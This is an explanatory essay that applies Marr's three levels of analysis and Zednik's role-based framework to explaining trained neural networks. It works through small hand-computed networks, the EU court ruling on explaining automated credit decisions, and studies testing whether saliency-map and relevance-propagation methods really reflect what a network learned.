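# Marr's levels of analysis as a framework for explaining trained neural networks

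## Marr's three levels and a network written out in matrices

The British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980) argued that understanding an information-processing system requires explanations at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the procedure that operates on them. The implementational level covers the physical medium that runs the procedure, such as nerve cells or silicon. Marr developed the levels to study vision, but he meant them to apply to any information-processing system. In recent years, philosophers and computer scientists have applied them to artificial neural networks. The philosopher Carlos Zednik, for example, has turned them into four questions that people may ask about an opaque AI system.

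Trained networks are an unusual object for Marr's framework. A physiologist can record only a small part of what goes on in a brain, but an engineer can print every number in a trained network, along with the arithmetic that combines them, and still be unable to explain how the network does what it does.

### The cash register

Marr (1982) came to the levels after becoming disappointed with recordings from single nerve cells, as he explains in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*. Physiologists had found cells with remarkably specific responses, including cells in the frog's retina that fire when a small dark disc moves in front of the animal like an insect. Marr shared the excitement at first, but by the early 1970s he had concluded that such recordings describe cells without explaining what the visual areas of the brain are doing. Even if someone found a "grandmother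 cell", one that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, he wrote, we would not know why it exists or how a brain could construct it from the outputs of other cells. Anyone who knew those answers should be able to program them on a computer.

Marr illustrates what was missing with a supermarket cash register. The register adds, taking a pair of numbers to a single number, such as (3, 4) to 7. Addition has properties that hold however the numbers are written: order and grouping do not matter, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has a negative that cancels it. Why the register adds rather than multiplies is a separate question, and the answer lies in what people expect when they shop. If you buy nothing, you should pay nothing. The order in which the cashier takes the goods should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each.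 Returning an item for a refund should leave you where you started. Each of these expectations matches one of the properties of addition.

The four conditions do not quite define addition, although Marr said that a mathematical theorem shows they do. A register that combined two prices by taking the cube root of the sum of their cubes would satisfy all four, but it would charge about 4.50 for items priced at 3 and 4. One more condition would be enough to define addition, for instance that a one-penny item raises any bill by exactly a penny. Marr's point still holds, because the extra condition also comes from what shops need, and nobody could find the reason for adding by opening up the register.

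Before the register can run, its designer has to choose a notation for numbers and a procedure that suits it. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman and 100101 in binary. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. It is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic numerals and whether it is a power of two in binary, while Roman numerals make multiplication hard. The usual procedure with Arabic numerals starts from the right and carries. To add 37 and 25, the register adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6, which gives 62. Other procedures also give 62, some faster and some with more tolerance for small errors in the data.

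The same algorithm can run in different materials. A child who adds from right to left on paper may be following the same algorithm that the cash register carries out in wires and transistors. Marr's other example is a machine that never loses at tic-tac-toe. It uses a fairly standard method, but its makers built it out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

Marr described the three levels as loosely coupled. Some procedures suit a given kind of hardware better than others. Connections are easier to make in a brain, where they grow in three dimensions, than on a flat circuit, so brains can use procedures that do many things at once. But each level still leaves a wide choice, and some phenomena need explaining at only one or two levels. The afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb is mostly a fact about the physical mechanisms of the eye. For the Necker cube, a line drawing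 that flips between two three-dimensional readings, some circuit in the brain must have two stable states, but few people would accept an account of the flipping that left out the two readings. Marr gave the most weight to the computational level. He compared researchers who look at nothing but nerve cells to explain perception with someone who examines feathers to find out how birds fly. The shape of a feather makes sense only to a person who knows some aerodynamics. Marr had earlier counted four levels, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976).

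### Levels of analysis, not of size

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of examining the same mechanism, as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*. These levels differ from levels in biology, which usually refer to parts and wholes, with molecules at the bottom, then cells, organs and animals. Nothing at Marr's computational level is bigger than anything at the implementational level. One can ask all three questions about the whole register or about a single wheel inside it: what the wheel computes and why, how it represents a digit, and what metal it is made of.

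The size of a part of a neural network does not determine its level of analysis, so a single artificial neuron does not necessarily belong to the implementational level, nor a whole network to the computational level.

Bechtel and Shagrir argue that even a very detailed account of the parts would not cover everything, although all three levels concern the same object. Their example is a pattern common in the gene circuits of cells, in which two elements each suppress the other. Biologists who modeled this pattern found that, over a broad range of settings, it behaves as a switch with a memory. It takes a strong signal to turn on, and it turns off only when the signal has dropped far below that strength. This holds whatever the two elements are. Without principles like this, an investigator would have to write equations for every part of every mechanism and simulate the whole. They could then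 explain a given behavior only by pointing to the simulation, which is the position anyone with a neural network's weights starts from.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. It does this mostly by multiplying by fixed numbers, its weights, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. For each row of a matrix, the network multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the list and adds the products to get one number, so a matrix with two rows produces a list of two. Between one matrix and the next, the network applies a simple rule to each number separately. Here the rule is the rectifier, or ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Each position in the resulting list is an artificial neuron.

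One run of this arithmetic, from an input through all the intermediate values to the output, is a forward pass. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in *Forward Propagation, Backward Propagation, and Computational Graphs*, writes it for a network with one intermediate layer in three lines:

z = W₁x  
h = φ(z)  
o = W₂h

Here x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices, φ is the rule applied to each number, and o is the output. (Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each intermediate value; this one does not.)

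Suppose a network of this shape has two inputs. Its first matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), its second matrix is the single row (1, 1), and the rectifier sits between them. For the input (7, 4), the first row gives 1 × 7 + (−1) × 4 = 3 and the second gives (−1) × 7 + 1 × 4 = −3. The rectifier turns the intermediate list (3, −3) into (3, 0), and the output row adds the two entries to give 3.

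If the input is (2, 9) instead, the first row gives 2 − 9 = −7 and the second gives −2 + 9 = 7. The rectifier turns (−7, 7) into (0, 7), and the output is 7.

The pattern holds for any inputs a and b. The first matrix produces a − b and b − a. These are opposites, so unless both are zero, exactly one is positive. The rectifier keeps the positive one and sets the other to zero, and the last step adds the two. The network therefore computes the absolute difference of its inputs. Without the rectifier, it would add a − b to b − a and return zero for every input.

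A person chose these six weights, but training can find much the same arrangement. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a small network with three inputs and six neurons, trained to return the absolute value of each input (the number without its minus sign). Apart from some freedom in how the weights scale, the trained network gave each input x two neurons, one carrying x when x is positive and one carrying −x when x is negative, and added the two. The absolute-difference network is the same circuit with a − b in place of x.

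This match breaks down when there are too many inputs for each to have its own neurons. At two neurons per input, forty neurons can handle twenty inputs. The researchers gave a network of that size a hundred inputs, most of them zero at any one time. When nonzero inputs were rare enough, every neuron helped compute the absolute values of several inputs. The network still approximated those values usefully, but nobody could work out its method by examining one neuron at a time.

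### The function, the steps and the training

Three things about even so small a network are easy to run together.

One is its input-output function, usually written f, which pairs every possible input with its output. Here f(a, b) = |a − b|. The function does not specify how the output is computed, just as "addition" does not specify carrying.

Marr's algorithmic level describes the steps that turn an input into an output. A second network has three neurons. Its first matrix has the rows (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its output row is (2, −1, 1). On (7, 4) the first matrix gives (3, 7, 4), the rectifier changes nothing, and the output is 6 − 7 + 4 = 3. On (2, 9) the first matrix gives (−7, 2, 9), the rectifier makes that (0, 2, 9), and the output is 0 − 2 + 9 = 7. The two networks always agree on inputs of zero or more, but they use different steps. The first network computes a − b and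 b − a and keeps whichever is positive. The second copies both inputs forward, subtracts a from b, and adds twice the amount, if any, by which a exceeds b. The networks can disagree on negative inputs. For (−3, −5) the first returns 2, which is correct, and the second returns 4. Someone who tested them only on inputs that are never negative, such as grocery prices, could not tell from the outputs which steps each network used.

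The last is the training that set the weights, if there was any. Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights. The network makes a forward pass on an example, and a formula called the loss scores how far the output is from the desired one. Backpropagation then works from the output back towards the input to calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and goes on to the next example. After training, the weights are fixed, and a forward pass involves no backpropagation. People use the word "algorithm" for both training and the forward pass, which causes a lot of confusion. The training algorithm is the procedure for adjusting the weights, while the learned algorithm is the procedure that the trained network carries out, described in terms of what the intermediate values represent.

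An image classifier may have learned from a million labeled photographs, but that fact doesn't explain how it gets from the pixels to the word "cat". Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Researchers understand the code well enough to teach it to students, but they understand the trained network far less. The cash register is different because an engineer designed it to add and knew how it would do so. Marr made a related complaint about the artificial intelligence of his day. He thought researchers mistook a program that performed a task for a theory of the task, and so lost the distinction between what the program did and how it did it.

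### A description with nothing missing

Large language models have billions of weights instead of six, and their forward pass includes operations that the small network lacks. The main one is attention, which lets the values computed for one word depend on those computed for others. Each operation still has an exact formula, so anyone who has the weights can compute every intermediate number for any input, repeat the run, or change one number and observe the effect. Only the developer can do this unless the weights are published, in which case anyone with enough hardware can. Either way, the weights and formulas together describe the network completely, matrix by matrix. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) adds that researchers who train a network themselves also know the learning rule and every training example, so they can perform virtually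 any experiment they like.

It is less clear what such a description explains. Much of the impression that it fully explains the small network comes from the algebra. To recognize that the six weights compute an absolute difference, someone had to notice that a − b and b − a are opposites. The purpose of the computation also can't be read from the weights. The result might be used as the distance between two houses on a street or the error in a measurement.

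In larger networks, even the plain arithmetic is hard to follow from the weights. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), researchers trained a language model to predict the outputs of small transformers (the type of network used for language models) from their raw weights. It never saw the same network twice, so it could not memorize the answers. They concluded that full simulation from the weights is possible for toy transformers, but only when the training spells out the computation step by step. Such a simulation reproduces the network's output, which a computer does anyway. Marr's remark about programming the answers on a computer set a demanding requirement for a theory of the brain, but a list of weights already meets it because the list is itself a program.

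Lillicrap and Kording conclude that a list of every weight and elementary operation describes a network completely, yet nobody they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. They doubt that a better description exists, at least for networks that do complicated things. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a compact set of rules for Go, and the networks that play it well reflect the complexity of the game. They report that networks that classify everyday photographs resist compression below roughly 100,000 numbers, and that a person cannot read even the compressed versions. Most of what such a network contains came from the world, which they consider incompressible.

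Marr would have expected a short description to be possible. His example was gas in a bottle, which physicists describe by temperature and pressure, without an equation for every particle. Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison because gas particles are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything the animal has learned. Their argument is strong against a short description that could replace the network and play Go itself, but weaker against less ambitious descriptions. Thermodynamics succeeds even though no one can compute a single molecule's path from temperature and pressure. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a satisfying description of every trained network is not guaranteed, but that it is reasonable to expect one more compressed than a list of all its weights and activity values.

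*On Simplicity and Complexity* proposes a test for such a description, based on a guideline from the physicist Richard Feynman. The description should let someone say something about the network's behavior without simulating the network in detail. A matrix-by-matrix description fails this test because it can only be used to simulate the network in detail. But it includes every number and operation, so if it falls short as an explanation, it must lack something other than detail.

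## Zednik's framework: who asks which question

Whether a list of weights explains anything may depend on who is reading it. Zednik (2019) builds a framework on this idea in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. The paper is about explainable AI, the field that develops techniques for making trained systems understandable. Zednik thinks the field has plenty of techniques but no standard for judging whether any of them has explained something, and he takes one from Marr. He considers only systems that already exist and sets aside the project of building simpler ones. The paper appeared online in 2019 and in the June 2021 issue of *Philosophy & Technology*.

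### Opaque to whom

People call a system opaque, or a black box, when they cannot tell why it does what it does or how it works. Zednik objects to explaining this opacity by the fact that developers did not choose the weights and so do not know how the weights produce the behavior. Developers can look up every weight, yet they are often the first to ask for a better explanation. Customers and regulators may find a system just as opaque, although they have neither the means nor the wish to study its weights.

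He therefore borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2009 about computer simulations in fields such as high-energy physics and molecular biology. A system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the system's epistemically relevant elements. The same system can therefore be opaque to a customer but transparent to an engineer, and it can become transparent to an agent who learns more about it. Humphreys also described a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which the agent cannot come to know all of these elements. He meant a practical limit set by the agent's time, money and computing power, so better analytic techniques can push it back.

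Humphreys did not say what makes an element epistemically relevant, so Zednik does. An element might be a step in turning the input into the output, or a momentary change in the system's state. It is epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the final output. This is best read as covering any element the agent could cite if she knew about it. Zednik's wording requires that she already know it, but then nobody could be ignorant of a relevant element and no system would be opaque to anyone. Zednik also relaxes Humphreys' requirement that the agent know all the relevant elements. To make a system transparent, he writes, an agent needs to know an appropriate set of them.

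Zednik deliberately leaves the word "explain" open. In an earlier draft, he illustrated this with a game of pool. The eight-ball moves because the cue ball hit it, its motion is a mathematical function of the cue ball's motion, and it went into the pocket because the player wanted to win and believed that this was the way to do it. Zednik counts all these kinds of explanation as legitimate and the elements they cite as equally real, but a given person may have use for only one kind. Weights can be relevant elements too, and an explanation that cites them may satisfy some people, but most people who deal with a trained system will need something else.

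### Six roles around a loan decision

To identify these people, Zednik uses a list of roles that Tomsett and colleagues drew up in 2018. Their example is a system that assesses loan risk. A bank trains it on earlier applicants' income, age, address and repayment record, and the system then estimates the bank's risk from a new applicant's data.

Creators build and maintain the system. Operators, such as bank tellers, enter the data and receive the output. Executors, perhaps back-office employees, use the output to decide whether to lend. The applicant is the decision-subject, and earlier applicants whose records were used to train the system are data-subjects. Examiners test the system for safety and legal compliance, audit it, or investigate it when something goes wrong. Zednik notes that most of these roles also exist for Marr's cash register. Cashiers operate it, engineers create it, shoppers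 are affected by its output, and tax auditors examine it. The register has no data-subjects, because it was not trained on anyone's records.

People in each role need to know particular things to do their part. A teller has to know the date format, because typing a date of birth as DDMMYYYY when the system expects YYYYMMDD will produce a meaningless score. If the system returns 0.794, an executor has to know that this indicates a fairly high risk. To detect discrimination, an examiner has to be able to tell whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. If she detects it, the engineer correcting the system must know which internal variables carry the influence of the birthplace to the score. Zednik concludes that there are many black box problems, and that which one a person faces depends on who they are and how they deal with the system.

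### Four questions about one score

Zednik applies Marr's levels to trained networks partly because networks, like brains, turn inputs into outputs in ways that nobody fully understands. His main reason is that the levels separate different kinds of question, and people in different roles seem to ask different kinds. He assigns a what-question and a why-question to the computational level, a how-question to the algorithmic level, and a where-question to the implementational level.

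A what-question asks for the input-output function f. For the loan system, the answer gives the value of RISK for every combination of INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS. The capitalized names refer to variables in the system rather than facts about a person. The score of 0.794 is the function's value for one applicant's data. A teller needs to know little more than that value, how to format the inputs, and that RISK is the value to pass on.

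A why-question asks what makes this behavior appropriate to its surroundings. People's actual incomes, ages and addresses are related to their risk of default, and Zednik follows Shagrir in calling this regularity f′. To answer the why-question, one shows that f corresponds to f′, so that INCOME stands for the applicant's income and 0.794 stands for a high risk of default. For that to be true, people with scores around 0.794 must default more often than people with low scores.

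Zednik says that the surroundings may be either those in which the system learned or those in which the bank uses it. These can differ, for example if the bank trained the system on records from prosperous years and is now lending in a recession. The system's f may then match the f′ of the earlier period closely but the present one badly, in which case a why-question has a good answer for the training data but none for today's applicants.

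Answering a how-question means identifying the states between input and output, which Zednik writes s₁, s₂ and so on, and the transitions between them. These belong to the learned algorithm, which he distinguishes from the training algorithm. He thinks the loan system probably sorts people into categories that combine the inputs in complicated ways, rather than just adding up weighted amounts of income and age. As an illustration, he supposes that these categories roughly match character traits such as honest, persevering or foolhardy. A bank employee might notice nothing unusual about an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme, while the system combines several pieces of data, places him among the foolhardy and rates him as risky. "Foolhardy" would then be one of the states leading to the score of 0.794. An engineer who knew this could change the score by altering the category or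 the step from it to the output.

A where-question is about which physical components realize these states and transitions. If the bank runs its system on ordinary computers, few people will care which part of the memory holds the "foolhardy" value. The question matters more for specialized hardware, such as the neuromorphic chips (modeled on nerve cells) that some developers use for vision in self-driving cars. After a fatal crash, investigators may have to recover data from a car that no longer runs, and would then need to know which component held it.

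Zednik adds that loan applicants may also ask where, because a system "in the cloud" runs on machines in a particular country, under that country's laws. The question is reasonable, but it is no longer Marr's, because knowing the country does not help explain how the hardware carries out the steps that end in 0.794.

| Role | Person in the loan example | Question | A suitable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
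| Operator | Bank teller | What | Enter the date as YYYYMMDD; RISK for this applicant is 0.794 |
| Executor | Back-office employee | Why | 0.794 indicates a high risk that the applicant will not repay |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why | A low income contributed to the refusal |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicant | Why | Which personal information the training records contain |
| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Why (how, in the preprint's conclusion) | Whether a foreign place of birth raises the score |
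| Creator | Software engineer | How | The categories that the system has learned, and their effect on the score |
| Creator | Hardware engineer | Where | The components that store and process these values |

The data-subject's row fits the why-question poorly. Zednik places her there because she is interested in the facts that the data represent, not their format. But someone who asks what a bank's training records contain about her is not asking why the system's behavior suits its environment, and a list of stored facts gives no information about a correspondence between f and f′.

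### Looking out and looking inside

Zednik argues that for several of the six roles, explaining a system means "looking out" at the environment where it learned and where people use it, not opening the black box. The executor can interpret 0.794 without knowing any internal states. How-questions and where-questions do require "looking inside", and Zednik connects them with intervention. A person who knows a state between input and output can change it, and so change the system's behavior more systematically than by trying different inputs. Zednik says that looking out can also answer what-questions, although he defines them by the system's own input and output states. Strictly speaking, a teller who asks what the system does needs to look only at what goes in and what comes out, not inside the system or out at the world.

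Zednik thinks that weights and the activity of single neurons are only rarely a useful answer to a how-question. Cognitive scientists usually explain behavior by describing calculations, or steps from one state to another, rather than by listing which nerve cell affects which, and he expects the same of explainable AI. Networks often learn representations that do not line up with individual weights, so a person could know every weight and not know that the network had a category like "foolhardy". The earlier draft claims that knowing the parameter values is neither necessary nor, in most cases, sufficient for transparency.

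Zednik also writes that many trained systems are unpredictable even to someone who knows all their parameters, but that person could predict the output by running the forward pass. He is more convincing when he says that there is often no way to know beforehand whether changing one weight will transform the system's behavior or make no visible difference. This depends on the network's size, though. In the six-weight network that computes |a − b|, changing the output row from (1, 1) to (1, 0) makes the network return a − b when a is greater than b, and zero otherwise. Anyone who has followed the arithmetic can predict this, and so can use the weights to answer a how-question. Nobody can predict such effects by reading the weights of a network with millions of them, so researchers use techniques such as feature detectors and diagnostic classifiers to find the intermediate states.

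### Do people in these roles ask these questions?

Zednik infers each role's question from what the role requires. He does not report asking tellers or applicants what they want to know, and he says only that people in a given role are "most likely" to ask a certain question. In his own examples, a role can benefit from answers to more than one kind of question. Creators also benefit from detailed answers to what-questions, for instance when they learn that a classifier hardly uses the pixels at the edge of an image and can do without them.

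He is also inconsistent about examiners. In the body of the preprint, he says that they are far more likely to be concerned with why-questions, and the step-by-step recipe at the end of the earlier draft agrees. The conclusion of the later preprint groups them with the creators, as people who ask how. This may be a slip, but examiners have reason to ask both. A regulator who suspects that the loan system penalizes foreign birth can take a thousand applications, change only the birthplace and compare the scores, without looking inside the system. But if she tests only typical applicants, she could miss a rule that affects unusual ones, just as tests on grocery prices could not tell the two small networks apart. If she knew the steps the system follows, she would know which unusual cases to try.

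Zednik has the examiner ask a why-question to find out whether a score is legitimate or discriminatory, but he defines a why-question as asking only whether f corresponds to f′. A discriminatory system can pass that test. If people born abroad did default more often in the bank's records, perhaps because employers paid them less, a system that penalized foreign birth would be tracking a real regularity, so f would correspond to f′. The system could still be unlawful.

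*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) makes a related criticism, aimed explicitly at Zednik's framework. It argues that matching techniques to what each group needs to know does not equip people to engage critically with the explanations they receive, because social and normative values matter as well. An applicant may fully understand that her address raised her score and still object that a bank should not judge people by where they live. McDermid, Jia and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, also link methods to people's purposes for seeking an explanation, and they regard those purposes as broadly ethical. Zednik could answer that his framework covers only the knowledge people need before they can argue about values. That seems fair for the applicant, who must know about the address before she can object to it. But it means that giving each role its answer will not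 settle many of these people's disputes.

Other researchers doubt that roles are the right way to sort people. Earlier work usually divided them by expertise, into experts and novices, or by function, as Tomsett and colleagues did. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) instead describes what a person knows separately from what that person needs from an explanation, and distinguishes formal, instrumental and personal knowledge. Two loan applicants have the same role, but one may be a statistician who wants to see the error rates and the other may never have heard of a risk score. Zednik concedes in a footnote that background, training and preferences affect which explanations a person can take in, but he leaves these differences aside. That works if the framework is used only to predict what kind of question a person asks, but the differences matter a great deal when it is also used to describe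 a suitable answer, as in the table's last column.

Evidence of what people want from explanations is thinner than these proposals suggest. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) reports on a workshop with academics, lawyers, policymakers and people from industry. The participants defined explainability in several ways, but every definition mentioned the people concerned, the setting in which they meet the model and the goal of the explanation. This supports Zednik's claim that explanations are relative to someone, but it makes that person's role only one of the things to know about them. Every definition also included the idea of summarizing the model in digestible pieces. But the participants were professionals, so their views are weak evidence of what a rejected applicant would ask.

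*Explanation for Whom?* gives the example of a developer and a regulator who read the same feature-attribution plot, a chart of how much each input contributed to an output. They may read it with equal care and still disagree about whether it has explained anything, because they came with different questions. This is consistent with Zednik's view. But the paper turns away from seeking either separate explanations for separate audiences or one explanation that is better for everyone, and Zednik's pairing of techniques with roles is an example of the first approach. His four questions hold up better against these criticisms than his assignment of them to roles. It is safer to ask an examiner or an applicant what she wants to know than to infer it from her position.

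### A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Zednik supported his alignment with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and entitles people to information about automated decisions that affect them. He took it to give applicants answers to why-questions, such as which factors led to a refusal, but not to entitle them to know how the system represents those factors or calculates the outcome. He was persuaded by the reasoning that a person's data belong to that person, while the data structures and processes belong to the company. He acknowledged that lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation at all.

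A dispute over a phone contract later brought this question to Europe's highest court. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. The company had told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that later had to enforce the ruling, this information actually showed her to have very good credit.

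The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert asked for the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much disclosure the GDPR required.

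In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and its result. A company cannot satisfy this right merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, the national court could accept a statement of the extent to which changes in the personal data would have led to a different result.

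A matrix-by-matrix description is both a formula and a detailed account of every step. If CK's score had come from a neural network, the company could not have met its duty by giving her the weights. The judges were applying a rule that information for the individual must be concise and in plain language. They did not hold that a formula explains nothing to anyone. The Vienna court's expert had a good reason for wanting the formula, which was to check whether the company's account was true. If a company tells CK that a higher income would have helped her, she cannot confirm it without the formula or some way of trying other inputs.

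The ruling fits Zednik's alignment only in part. The judges' phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" sounds more like an answer to a how-question than he expected. They arrived at it partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English version has "logic", the Czech uses a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. But the kind of answer they were ready to accept is about the input-output function. Suppose the applicant with the score of 0.794 learns that she would have scored 0.41 if her income had been a third higher. She now knows the output of f for one more input. She does not know which categories the system used on the way, or whether people with higher incomes really are more likely to repay. By Zednik's definitions, she has received an answer to a what-question in terms she can recognize, although he assigned why-questions to applicants and wrote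 that the GDPR did not extend to what-questions.

The judges also gave less weight than Zednik to the company's ownership of its methods. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more, and Austrian law normally denied access in such cases. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion of this kind. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

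### Explanations without familiar concepts

Zednik's examples work because someone can name what the system has learned, such as "foolhardy" in the loan system. He calls this semantic interpretability: a person can take the system's variables to represent recognizable features of the world. But machine learning is good at finding subtle regularities, and people may have no word for some of them. Cognitive scientists have had the same difficulty, and many of their models no longer treat every state as a representation. These researchers simplify the system mathematically, or reduce it to fewer dimensions, and can still describe it, predict its behavior and intervene on it. Zednik suggests that explainable AI might move in this direction, and that semantic interpretability "may not always be essential".

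This may be true for engineers. One of them might discover a quantity inside the loan system that matches no trait or circumstance anyone can name, but find that the score always drops when she lowers it. This gives her part of an answer to her how-question, and she can use it to repair the system, but it is useless to the applicant. Zednik accepts that laypeople need to know why a bank rejected their loan, even if they do not need to understand the processes behind visual perception. When only experts can follow the explanation, he proposes that society rely on them, for example as witnesses in court who help protect the rights of people who cannot know the relevant facts themselves.

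The Court of Justice allows for something similar when it sends trade secrets to a judge or regulator, but because the information is confidential, not because it is difficult. Under its reading of the GDPR, expert testimony could support an explanation to the applicant but not replace one. The bank can give her an explanation before anyone has named the engineer's quantity. It can tell her that a higher income would have lowered her score, because she understands what income is, whatever the system computes between the two.

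## Which explanation techniques answer which question

Zednik tried his framework on several techniques that were in use in 2019. In his view, input heatmaps answer what- and why-questions, feature detectors answer how-questions and sometimes where-questions, and diagnostic classifiers answer only how-questions. Other researchers have tested these kinds of technique, sometimes before he wrote. A common test is to apply a technique to a network that has learned nothing. If the explanation looks just as good, it probably doesn't explain what the network learned.

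### Heatmaps and local approximations

A heatmap marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the output, such as the pixels that led a network to classify an image as a 2. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can produce a heatmap by starting with the network's score for the chosen answer and working back towards the input. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed.

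In the six-weight network that computes |a − b|, the input (7, 4) activates only the first intermediate neuron, and LRP assigns that neuron the whole score of 3. This 3 is the sum of 7 from a and −4 from b, so LRP assigns 7 to a and −4 to b. A popular variant of LRP counts only positive contributions, so it assigns the whole score of 3 to a and nothing to b, even though raising b by one would lower the output by one.

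Zednik thought heatmaps gave operators unusually detailed answers to what-questions. A teller who sees a suspiciously high risk score could learn from a heatmap that the score depended heavily on the date of birth and hardly at all on the surname, and would check the format of the date first. A hacker could use the same information to find small changes that fool the system.

To answer why-questions, Zednik relied on a person recognizing something in the region a heatmap highlights. In his example, heatmaps for handwritten digits highlight pixels that together look like the digit, and he concluded that the network answers "2" because the image depicts a 2. He contrasted this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that seemed to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but had learned to tell sunny photos from cloudy ones, because the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and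 the enemy tanks under cloud. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds.

This use of heatmaps fails when the highlighted parts don't resemble anything a person can name. Zednik suggested that LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) might then help. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, runs the system on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Around (7, 4), the small network's output is exactly a − b, so LIME would find weights of 1 and −1. Around (2, 9), the output is b − a, so the weights would be −1 and 1. Around (5, 5), the copies fall on both sides of the line where a equals b, so no weighted sum fits them all. Zednik noted that such an approximation holds only for a narrow range of inputs and may misrepresent the system.

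### Heatmaps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and compared the heatmaps at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks reproduced more than 95% of those labels, which is possible only by memorizing them.

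Some methods passed. Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training.

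Other methods fell in between, including one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a basic form of LRP gives the same result as this method in rectifier networks without biases. In the small network, for example, the gradient at (7, 4) is (1, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives 7 and −4 again.

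This weakens Zednik's digit example. The background in the usual images of handwritten digits is zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are. Any network will produce a map shaped roughly like the digit, so a map that looks like a 2 is poor evidence that the network has learned to recognize a 2. The signs of the values do depend on the weights, but someone looking for a familiar shape is likely to miss them.

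In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested LRP on well-known image classifiers, using 200 photographs. They found that maps from the variant that counts only positive contributions barely depend on the last layers, which produce the network's answer. For one photograph, the maps explaining the answers "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical.

It has been proved that if an attribution method passes back only positive shares of relevance, each layer blends the relevance a little more, and after enough layers the starting neuron hardly matters. Suppose each layer sends 80% of one neuron's relevance to neuron A and 20% to neuron B, and splits another neuron's relevance 40% to A and 60% to B. After five layers with the same shares, the splits are about 67 to 33 and 66 to 34, so the maps for a "cat" output and a "dog" output would be nearly the same.

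Including negative contributions can prevent this problem. The basic form of LRP does not have it, and neither do methods such as LIME that treat the network as a black box. But a common LRP setting that includes some negative contributions still had it, and settings that weighted them heavily enough to avoid it gave noisy maps. Researchers had already used the positive-only variant to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

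*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes these tests because the result of randomizing a model depends on the task. It used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. The paper concluded that sanity checks give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of how methods such as guided backpropagation and LRP can identify regions that affect the model's output when covered, yet be insensitive to random weights.

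A heatmap may show which part of an image is important without showing what the network does with it. This is useful for some what-questions. For example, if heatmaps for a tank detector consistently highlighted the clouds instead of the tank, they would be good evidence of a mistake. But no single image can answer a why-question, which concerns how the system fits its environment.

### Attributions that add up

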